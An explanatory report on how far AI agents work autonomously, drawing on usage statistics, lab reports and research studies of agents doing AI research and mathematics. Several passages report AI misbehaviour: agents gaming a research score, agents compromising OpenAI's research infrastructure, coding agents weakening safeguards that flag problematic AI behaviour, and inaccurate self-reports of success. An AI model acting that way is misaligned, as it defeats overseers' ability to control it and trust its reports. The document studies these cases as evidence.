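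METR estimated a 50% horizon of about two hours for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model in the sample. Anthropic (2026) puts the equivalent at about 3.5 hours for its API, which mostly serves businesses, and about 19 hours for its chat product, Claude.ai. The model was largely the same in both, so most of this difference must come from the tasks and the way people worked with it. In a conversation, a person can divide a long job into short steps and correct each one before the next. The 19-hour figure is for a person and Claude working together, so it isn't evidence that Claude could do 19 hours of work alone.

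People also choose tasks they expect an agent to complete. Suppose an office has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and an agent succeeds at 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second. If it were given every task, it would complete 60% of them. But if the staff have learned the difference, and nine of every ten tasks they hand over are of the first kind, the recorded success rate will be 84%.

The same effect can hide progress. If the agent's success rate on the harder tasks doubles to 60% and the staff start handing over both kinds equally often, the recorded rate falls to 75%. Users do change which tasks they hand over. The share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated value of an average session rose by 27%.

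Even an accurate success rate covers only what happened in the session. Anthropic can't see whether anyone later used the code. Its classifications also come from Claude, which may overrate its own work.

### What builders of agents report

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents between April and November 2025 for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Their main results cover the 86 surveyed systems that people were using or piloting. Among the 60 systems for which respondents gave a number of steps, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five.

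Developers usually set these limits on purpose. In 16 of the 20 cases covered by interviews, they had fixed the sequence of steps in advance, so those systems count as workflows under Anthropic's definition. Only one agent could explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests.

Reliability was the biggest problem. When asked for their top priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. Teams coped by letting agents read data but not change it, or by requiring approval at critical steps. Runs may therefore seem short because of restricted permissions when the underlying cause is the agents' limited capability. If the agents failed less often, many of these teams would presumably let them run longer.

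The ranking probably understates legal and organisational obstacles. An agent that a legal department had blocked would not be among the 86, and the people who build agents are likely to notice technical problems first.

Checking an agent's output is difficult in most of these fields. Among 31 systems with data on evaluation, 74% relied on people to check the output. Coding was a rare case in which tests could do much of the checking. One interviewed team, whose agent prepares insurance approval requests for doctors, learned of mistakes only later, through lost money or delayed approvals for patients.

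A better model didn't always help straight away. Developers had tuned their instructions and tests to a particular model's behavior, and a new model could stop them from working, so one team kept running old models alongside new ones.

The interviewed teams used models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are far weaker than today's. The typical number of steps may now be much higher, but no later survey has repeated the count. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, based on a late 2025 survey of over 500 technical leaders, describes agents in use well beyond single-step automation. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' findings, since an agent can do many steps in total and still stop for a person every five steps.

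### Permission, security, liability and trust

Some limits would remain even if an agent never made a mistake, such as lacking the password to an account. Five of the 20 teams told Pan and colleagues that connecting an agent to older systems, under existing security and compliance rules, restricted what it could do or where they could use it. Security is a particular concern because 69% of the surveyed agents retrieved confidential data. A more capable agent might resist attackers better, but a break-in would still expose everything the agent could access.

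A hospital or bank is liable for what its agent does to patients or customers, so it may want a person to approve even decisions the agent nearly always gets right. Companies can avoid much of this risk by using agents internally first, as several of the interviewed teams did. Only 0.8% of agents' actions on Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible, so usage records contain little evidence about work in which mistakes can't be undone.

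People may not trust a tool even when it works. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise jobs around AI. According to a Taiwanese news report, 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), some companies built working automation and then shelved it because staff objected, the work was unevenly shared or support was lacking. One law firm went back to its old process.

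Employees may have good reasons to resist. A Chinese account of the interviews, 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), reports that 55% of the uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output, while only 7% directly benefited employees. An executive found that staff were hiding the ten hours a week they saved because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

The interviews also revealed ordinary capability failures. A chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast used outdated assumptions. Experiences like this can make distrust reasonable. Better agents could reduce that distrust over time, but they wouldn't determine who benefits from the time saved.

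### A code rewrite and a shop

Two kinds of long job show how much agents depend on having something to check their work against. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from another programming language to Rust. Claude rewrote the original's roughly 535,000 lines of code in 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

That is about 100 lines of the original for every minute of an eight-hour working day, far too many for one person to read closely. Supervision on this scale is possible because the old program defines the right behaviour. If the old and new versions give different results, something is probably wrong, and existing tests can find many of these differences automatically.

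A larger rewrite at GitHub took about three and a half months and produced more than 800,000 lines of code for the software behind GitHub's Copilot agent, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026) by Engineer's Codex. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work and estimated that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two. Both rewrites were described after they had succeeded, so they don't show how often such attempts fail.

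In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people handled the physical work. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts.

The shop did have a score, its profit, but a monthly loss doesn't show which of hundreds of decisions caused it. There was also no earlier, correct version of the shop to compare it with. In a second phase, newer models with improved tools and stricter procedures did much better, although people could still persuade them to make bad deals.

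The comparison is imperfect because the rewrites used much stronger models than the first shop did. Still, it suggests that the length of a job is a poor guide to how much supervision it needs. One supervisor can be enough for an agent working through half a million lines of code if tests catch its mistakes, but an agent can also need help setting a price, which takes only a minute.

### When human attention runs out

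Few companies use agents as heavily as Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, the agents that employees directed ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio was higher in research. The ratio leaves out fully autonomous agents, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news report by 华尔街见闻. It also measures running time, and an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

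Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent about 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. In a ten-hour session with that split, doubling the agent's speed would save one hour, while halving the waits would save four.

But an idle agent isn't necessarily a problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent does little harm if the employee is doing something more useful in the meantime, and it doesn't show that the company needs more staff.

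The volume of output is better evidence. Assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute, the study estimated how long employees in each department would need to read everything their agents produced in a week.

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
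| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so engineers must be leaving most of this text unread. They don't need to read it all if tests check the code and the agent's final report is accurate. But the evidence on self-monitoring shows that many such reports contain false or unsupported claims, and engineers who can't rely on a report have to look at the work behind it. Weak self-monitoring therefore causes part of the shortage of attention, and agents that reliably reported their own failures would reduce it.

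Agents also ask for people's attention without distinguishing minor requests from urgent ones. One engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as they would for a bleeding finger. Hochstein traces this to a problem researchers described more than twenty years ago, that software can't time its interruptions well if it can't model what a person is doing. Employees have responded by building agents that sort other agents' requests and review their output. The share of sessions spent on this "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22%.

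*Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that code submissions per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold from December 2025. The study compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't, and the adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers chose when to adopt agents, though, so those who expected the largest benefit may have started first. Colleagues deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, but code that is kept isn't necessarily valuable.

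Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these results. Researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report and its framing shortly before an expected stock market listing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). Few employers resemble Anthropic, whose staff work mostly with text and code, know the models unusually well and can build their own tools for supervising them. Staff at a company without those advantages could find they can supervise far fewer agents, or could refuse to use them long before reaching that limit.

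## Records of agents doing research inside AI laboratories

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on how their own researchers use agents. These researchers are experts, so when an agent fails, the user's inexperience is less likely to be the cause than it would be elsewhere.

### How much work OpenAI's agents do

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made modest use of coding agents. OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work in its research organisation. By October, the average was 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

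These figures measure running time, which is a poor guide to output. eWeek explains that OpenAI adds up the hours of all agents and sub-agents, including those that run at the same time. The August figure is about 25 hours a day per researcher, equivalent to about one agent running around the clock, and the October figure is equivalent to about two agents.

Spending grew faster than running time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. OpenAI attributes the increase partly to more expensive models and to changes in models and scaffolds.

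OpenAI sorted the text the agents produced into Epoch AI's categories of research work. Code for research and infrastructure dominated in January. By August, code, technical help and the monitoring of training runs had all grown, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the text. That small share is weak evidence about the agents' planning ability, because a one-paragraph decision can direct a week of coding.

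The growth in technical help was also visible outside the agents' own records. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal help channels, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel that had taken over the questions. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't depend on a model's rating of its own work.

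### Success on tasks that researchers delegate

In a second report in November, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed a task without any human intervention. The table groups the results by how long a person would have needed to do the task.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI's September figures also counted tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in, and OpenAI later updated its method, so the success rates in the two reports aren't comparable.

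Agents did worse on longer tasks, but the drop was smaller than a constant failure rate would predict. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 46% of tasks of one length would complete 21% (0.46²) of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI's agents completed 35%. Researchers may have delegated only the long tasks that looked promising, which would make the drop smaller, as it does in ordinary use.

Changes in the kinds of work delegated to agents could also explain part of the improvement since March, as OpenAI warned. This effect might be large, because OpenAI's success rates differ widely by kind of work. From August 1 to October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run trained models and serve them to users.

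Suppose these were the only two kinds of task and their success rates never changed. If researchers had delegated only serving code in March, agents would have succeeded 25% of the time. If 39% of the tasks in October had been monitoring, the average would have been 46%. The change in the mix of tasks alone would then have produced almost the entire reported rise.

This example is extreme, since researchers delegate many other kinds of work. But monitoring's share of the agents' output grew noticeably between January and August. Researchers also delegated more high-level work, which probably lowered success rates. Agents have very likely improved, but the rise from 23% to 46% doesn't measure by how much.

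### Why serving code is harder than monitoring

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the result for serving code as a 75% failure rate. This overstates the problem because it counts tasks that agents completed with some help as failures. Even so, the gap of 54 percentage points between training-run checks and serving code at the same company is large.

Monitoring a training run mostly means checking logs and measurements for known signs of trouble. Agents can check again a few minutes later, so missing a sign once may not matter. Code that serves a model to users has to fit into a large existing system and stay correct and fast under heavy use. Some of its requirements may be unwritten, and a mistake may appear only when many people use the model at once.

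The low rate more likely reflects difficulty working out unstated requirements and finding mistakes that no ready-made test catches, which are problems of generalisation and self-monitoring. Trouble writing fast code is an unlikely explanation, because Claude far outperforms people on Anthropic's repeated test of speeding up training code, which calls for similar skills. The main difference is that Anthropic fixes that test's goal and correctness checks in advance.

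This comparison is only suggestive, because the companies used different models and tasks, and serving tasks may have been longer. OpenAI could narrow down the cause by reporting why people intervened. If they often had to remind agents how the system works, that would point to poor memory. Frequent changes of approach would suggest poor planning. If people mostly stepped in after an agent had wrongly reported success, the main weakness would be self-monitoring.

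The 79% for monitoring is also hard to interpret without knowing how many training runs had problems. If one run in five had a problem, an agent that always reported a healthy run would be right 80% of the time while catching none of the problems. The share of problems that agents caught and the number of false alarms they raised would be much more informative.

Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop", meaning large amounts of poor work. They said the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra had come from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

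### Open-ended problems and the speed test at Anthropic

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the company's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. A separate copy of Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction.

In one of these tasks, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, when such work would normally take two or three days.

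"Open-ended" here means that the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like, but once Claude proposed one, anybody could test it by checking whether the jobs still crashed. A question such as which kind of model to train next is open-ended in a stronger sense, because a bad answer may look reasonable for months. The 76% is therefore good evidence that Claude can search for a solution on its own, but much weaker evidence that it can choose a research direction.

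The test of speeding up training code removes even the first kind of uncertainty. Anthropic calls the test's cycle of rewriting, running and timing code a miniature version of an experimental research loop. Within a year, Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times, which reduced the running time from about a third of the original to about 2%. A skilled person who reaches a speed-up of 4 times in four to eight hours has halved the running time twice, while Claude's best result equals nearly six halvings.

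A person with more time would presumably get beyond 4 times, so the test doesn't establish the limit of human ability. It does show that agents can improve on their own work over many rounds. With a fast, reliable score, Claude can identify which changes failed and build on the ones that worked, but most research decisions don't come with such a score.

### How Anthropic's automation index works

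Anthropic's R&D Automation Index applies Epoch AI's automation levels to all of the company's AI research and development, including the work researchers kept for themselves, which success rates on delegated tasks leave out. According to The Rundown AI, the share of the company's AI R&D that Claude led (AL4) rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Suppose researchers at another company delegate 40% of their work to agents, which complete 46% of it without help. The agents' success rate is then 46%, but they complete only about 18% of the researchers' work unaided. OpenAI's and Anthropic's headline figures therefore measure different things, and a higher percentage does not by itself show that either company is ahead.

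In Anthropic's example of how people and agents share work, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair and then asks an engineer whether to deploy it. Claude might be able to make that decision too. Work can therefore stay below full autonomy (AL5) because the company wants a person to approve it.

The index weights tasks by human working time, so a task that takes 20 hours counts ten times as much as one that takes two. This is sensible, but the result depends on when the hours are counted. Suppose a team spends ten hours a week on debugging and ten on choosing experiments, and Claude then takes the lead in debugging. With the original hours as weights, AI leads 50% of the work. If people then spend only one hour a week on debugging and the weights are updated to match, AI leads 9%. An index with constantly updated weights could stay low while agents took over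 one task after another.

A single threshold can also exaggerate change. If Claude needed slightly less direction on many tasks, those tasks could all move from AL3 to AL4 at about the same time, and the share led by AI would jump. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months could reflect a sudden gain in ability or steady improvement across a large group of similar tasks.

### Models that rate their own work

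Claude made the judgements behind the 76% and some of the ratings behind the index. For its September report, OpenAI used an agent to classify whether a task had succeeded. Model judges have been far too generous elsewhere. On the Remote Labor Index, for example, they passed more than twice as many projects as human evaluators.

A judge with a fixed degree of generosity can't explain the whole rise at Anthropic, however. Suppose the judge recognises every real success and wrongly passes a constant share, *f*, of the failures. If the true success rate is *p*, the measured rate is:

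*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

The measured rate was 26% at the start, so *f* can't have been above 26%. Even with *f* at 26%, a measured rate of 76% in May implies a true rate of about 68%. The measured rate could have risen this much without real progress only if the judge became more lenient or the tasks became easier. Both are possible, since newer models may write more convincing accounts of failed work, and Anthropic notes that changing workloads cause short-term swings in the success rate.

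Over the past year, Anthropic's staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often, including on the hardest tasks. This measure is imperfect, because people who trust an agent more may also watch it less closely.

OpenAI's September figures leave out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Outcomes are probably unclear most often when no test can determine success, so these figures are least informative about the kind of research in which self-monitoring matters most.

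### What lines of code leave out

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to write code of very little value. The productivity figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound. For example, a researcher might now build an elaborate chart for a question that once got a quick glance at a spreadsheet, adding hundreds of lines of code but perhaps only a minute's worth of insight.

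Counting lines of code can also understate the value of good work. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says nobody would otherwise have done this work, so it didn't bring the next model four years closer. A commenter on the Redwood Research blog similarly objected that measuring the fraction of work done by AI ignores how AI changes the work a company chooses to do.

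Code quality has apparently improved too. Many at Anthropic, though not all, think that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. Anthropic also tested an automated Claude reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of its chat service, which makes it useful as an extra check.

### What independent researchers want to measure

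*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics because benchmarks alone may not reflect what happens inside a company. The table lists eight of them and what each could reveal.

| Metric | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Researchers' use of time | Whether people have moved from writing code to choosing and checking work |
| Randomised comparisons of people and AI | What AI contributes when nobody picks the tasks that suit it |
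| Capital share of research spending | Whether computing is replacing human labour |
| Distribution of computing power | Which kinds of research get the most resources |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Whether agents influence the direction of research |
| Reviews of past oversight | How many of the agents' errors got past people |
| Subversion incidents | How often agents work around the controls on them |
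| Permission lists | What agents may do without approval |

Randomised comparisons would most directly address the problem of changing delegation. A laboratory could take 200 tasks from its to-do list before anyone decided who should do them, randomly assign half to agents and half to researchers, and have people grade the results without knowing who produced them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such trials take much more effort than benchmarks or staff surveys. Researchers may also resent giving an important task to an agent they expect to fail.

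No single metric would be enough. Chan and colleagues give the example of a company that uses AI for a growing number of high-stakes decisions while also finding more defects in AI-generated research. Either trend alone might be harmless, but together they would be alarming. Some figures are commercially sensitive, so the paper suggests that companies could share them only with auditors or government officials.

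The laboratories have started to publish some of this. Alongside its automation index, Anthropic proposed measures of how well people oversee its agents and how it allocates computing power. OpenAI estimated how researchers' contributions were divided among research areas and found that contributions to safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI calls this estimate a proxy, not a full count of working time. The estimate also shows only which subjects people worked on, not whether they spent their days choosing experiments or reviewing agents' code.

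Outsiders can verify little of this without the companies' cooperation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees, but did not have unrestricted access to its systems or unreleased models. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor measures like its automation index from inside the company.

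### Limits shared with ordinary use

AI laboratories have expert users and results that can be checked quickly, which eases several of the limits that hold agents back elsewhere. This helps explain why an agent at Anthropic could trace tens of thousands of crashing jobs to one bad setting, while agents at many other companies stop for approval every few steps.

Even experts need to check a model's work. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request demanded more expertise. Reading and writing, which have no automatic test, made up over half of the average scientist's use. The study covers mostly conversations, so it can't be compared directly with the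 laboratories' records of agents.

Human attention was already scarce at Anthropic in June 2026, when The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that code review had become the constraint. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." If researchers lose track of what their agents have built, their expertise becomes less useful for catching mistakes.

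Computing power matters far more in AI laboratories than in most offices. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the best agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that researchers value agents highly and would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their computing power. OpenAI also ran a record number of experiments per researcher in August, but it had far more computing power than in 2025, so agents alone don't explain the record.

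Security restricts agents in both settings, and the restrictions can be tighter for more capable agents because they might do more damage. On July 20, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with much stricter controls. Reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted, and OpenAI paused it for two weeks on the newest models intended for release. In October, OpenAI reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

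## Research judgement: tests and complete research projects

Many researchers at AI laboratories see judgement as the last clear advantage people have over agents, and Anthropic also describes it as a human strength for now. The table shows how the four kinds of decision that judgement involves apply to the imagined week of making a training job cheaper.

| Decision | A bad decision during the week | Abilities it depends on |
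|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Making training cheaper when cleaner data would have helped the company more | Generalisation, because past examples may not show what a new answer is worth |
| Choosing experiments | Testing a new number format on a run too short to reveal the collapse | Generalisation, and memory of how earlier tests misled |
| Trusting results | Accepting a speed-up that came from skipping data | Self-monitoring |
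| Abandoning dead ends | Tuning a hopeless method for three days, or dropping a good one after a flawed test | Self-monitoring, and memory of what has failed and why |

Better memory and self-monitoring would probably help least with choosing a problem. An agent that remembers everything and admits every error can still spend a month on a question that isn't worth answering.

### Picking the next step

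Anthropic tested several Claude models on some of these decisions, using real Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026. In each session, a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and took a detour before getting back on track. Anthropic gave the models the record up to the detour and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice.

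Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the suggestion from Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, 51% of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

Selecting moments when the researcher went wrong favours the model. Suppose someone collected positions where a chess grandmaster had blundered and asked a club player for a move in each. The club player would often improve on the blunder but would still lose almost every game to the grandmaster. The judge also knew that the researcher's choice had led to a detour, but nobody tried the model's suggestion, which might have led to a worse one.

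Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions 64% of the time at detours and 20% of the time at strong moves, about 68% of the researchers' decisions would need to be detours for the model to match them overall (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5). This estimate is rough, because selecting strong moves favours the researcher.

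The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. With 129 moments, each figure has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The judge may also give newer Claude models higher scores because of how they write. In every session, a person had already chosen the problem, so the test covers choosing experiments and avoiding dead ends within an investigation.

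### A research project with a score

A complete project tests many such decisions in a row. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. People may face this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

The experiment used two small models, a weak "teacher" and a stronger "student", and the main task was to judge which of two chat replies was better. Success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

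share recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher scores 60% and the student would score 80% if it trained on correct answers. A method that brings the student to 70% then recovers half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model use. This shows that agents can design a long series of experiments and improve on their own results, including in directions the researchers had expected to fail. It doesn't show that an agent is better per hour, because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as the researchers if they worked eight-hour days.

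People still contributed some of the judgement by choosing the problem and the score, and by giving each agent a different broad direction to explore. When the agents chose their own directions, they soon converged on a few, made slower progress and ended with a lower score. Agents also did worse with more detailed guidance, when they had to follow a fixed workflow or start from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance.

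Wen and colleagues suggest that if taste only means picking research directions that turn out well, agents may need diversity more than taste. This is plausible when each training run takes less than two hours, as in their study, because agents can try almost everything. It is much less plausible when one experiment uses thousands of chips for a month.

The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. Some trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct. On a programming task, the agents ran the code they were supposed to judge, which made the weak teacher unnecessary. Wen and colleagues had chosen the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to cheat on.

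The best method also worked on separate mathematics and programming data, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, it raised the score by 0.5 points, which could be chance. They suspect they applied the method poorly, since they tried only one way of extracting the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data. People still had to decide whether a high score meant real progress.

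### Open questions without a score

The CRUX project tested AI agents on open-ended research without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect a change in the character of the data given to a model that analyses tables.

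For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for graphics processors to write a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

The engineering went well. The agents repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. Nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

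The agents also began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' first approaches. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them when the results were poor. On the personas question, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the other question, it rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called the conclusion "a huge leap".

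The two agents therefore gave up on promising ideas too quickly and kept working on unpromising papers for too long. A separate AI reviewer within the scaffold never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and neither started again.

The AI reviews already contained many of the objections that the human experts later raised, but the agents treated fatal flaws and minor complaints as equally important, so better error detection alone wouldn't have solved the problem. The agents were much better at catching plain factual errors. Sub-agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to check their work, caught all five.

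The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early on but later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the length limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these failures partly to memory, because the scaffold lost information when it compressed the record. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent, so a shortage of money doesn't explain the poor papers.

To check whether the scaffold had caused the mistakes, they repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent found a real dataset but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It also spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing its best one properly.

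The low grades may have other explanations. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They had spent months on their questions and may have preferred their own approaches. The agents had to submit a paper even if they had found nothing, which may have encouraged them to write up negative results. The collaborators disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into early conclusions.

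Two rejections are also weak evidence of how often agents fail. If agents could answer a share *p* of such questions well, they would fail twice in a row with probability (1 − *p*)², which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 78%. Ruling out a success rate above 10% with the same confidence would take 29 failures in a row. The detailed logs are more useful for showing how agents fail, because similar mistakes appeared on both questions and with both models. The weak-supervision project shows that agents can succeed at such work, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often they would.

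### Papers that passed peer review

AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers, who didn't know which papers were written by AI. The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI, wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR 2025, another leading AI conference. According to Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist*, one received an average score of 6.33, above the acceptance threshold and in the top 45% of submissions. The other two fell short. The Decoder reports that people supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit. Workshops typically accept 60% to 70% of papers, while main conferences accept 20% to 30%.

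Zochi, a system from the company Intology, met the higher standard with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a conference on language research. People helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers. In August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues still chose both papers, which are from 2025, as their examples of success under blind review.

Whether a conference accepts a paper depends partly on chance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the accepted ones. If each paper had a 10% chance, a developer who submitted 20 would have an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The CRUX reviewers may have been biased, but they knew the questions far better than most conference reviewers do, and the agents could not improve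 their odds by submitting dozens of papers.

### Long-open problems in mathematics

The results in mathematics are much stronger. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs in a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 more problems.

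*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42% of the problems, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so searching for exceptions to a rule can't account for most of them. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

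This is good evidence of originality. Mathematicians had worked on many of these problems for years, so the model couldn't simply repeat a known answer. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson refers to the "clever new ideas" in the papers and expects mathematicians who understand them to find many further uses (Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*). The model also had to choose its own approaches and give up on those that failed. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it did this, because OpenAI published summaries of the model's attempts for only ten problems.

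The model's ability to choose problems remains untested. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. People had already stated each one precisely and judged it worth solving. In a June interview quoted by Willison (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao imagined large collaborations in which people would take the creative parts and AI would do most of the technical work. Although people still supplied the questions, the October results don't fit that division well, because finding a new proof is creative work.

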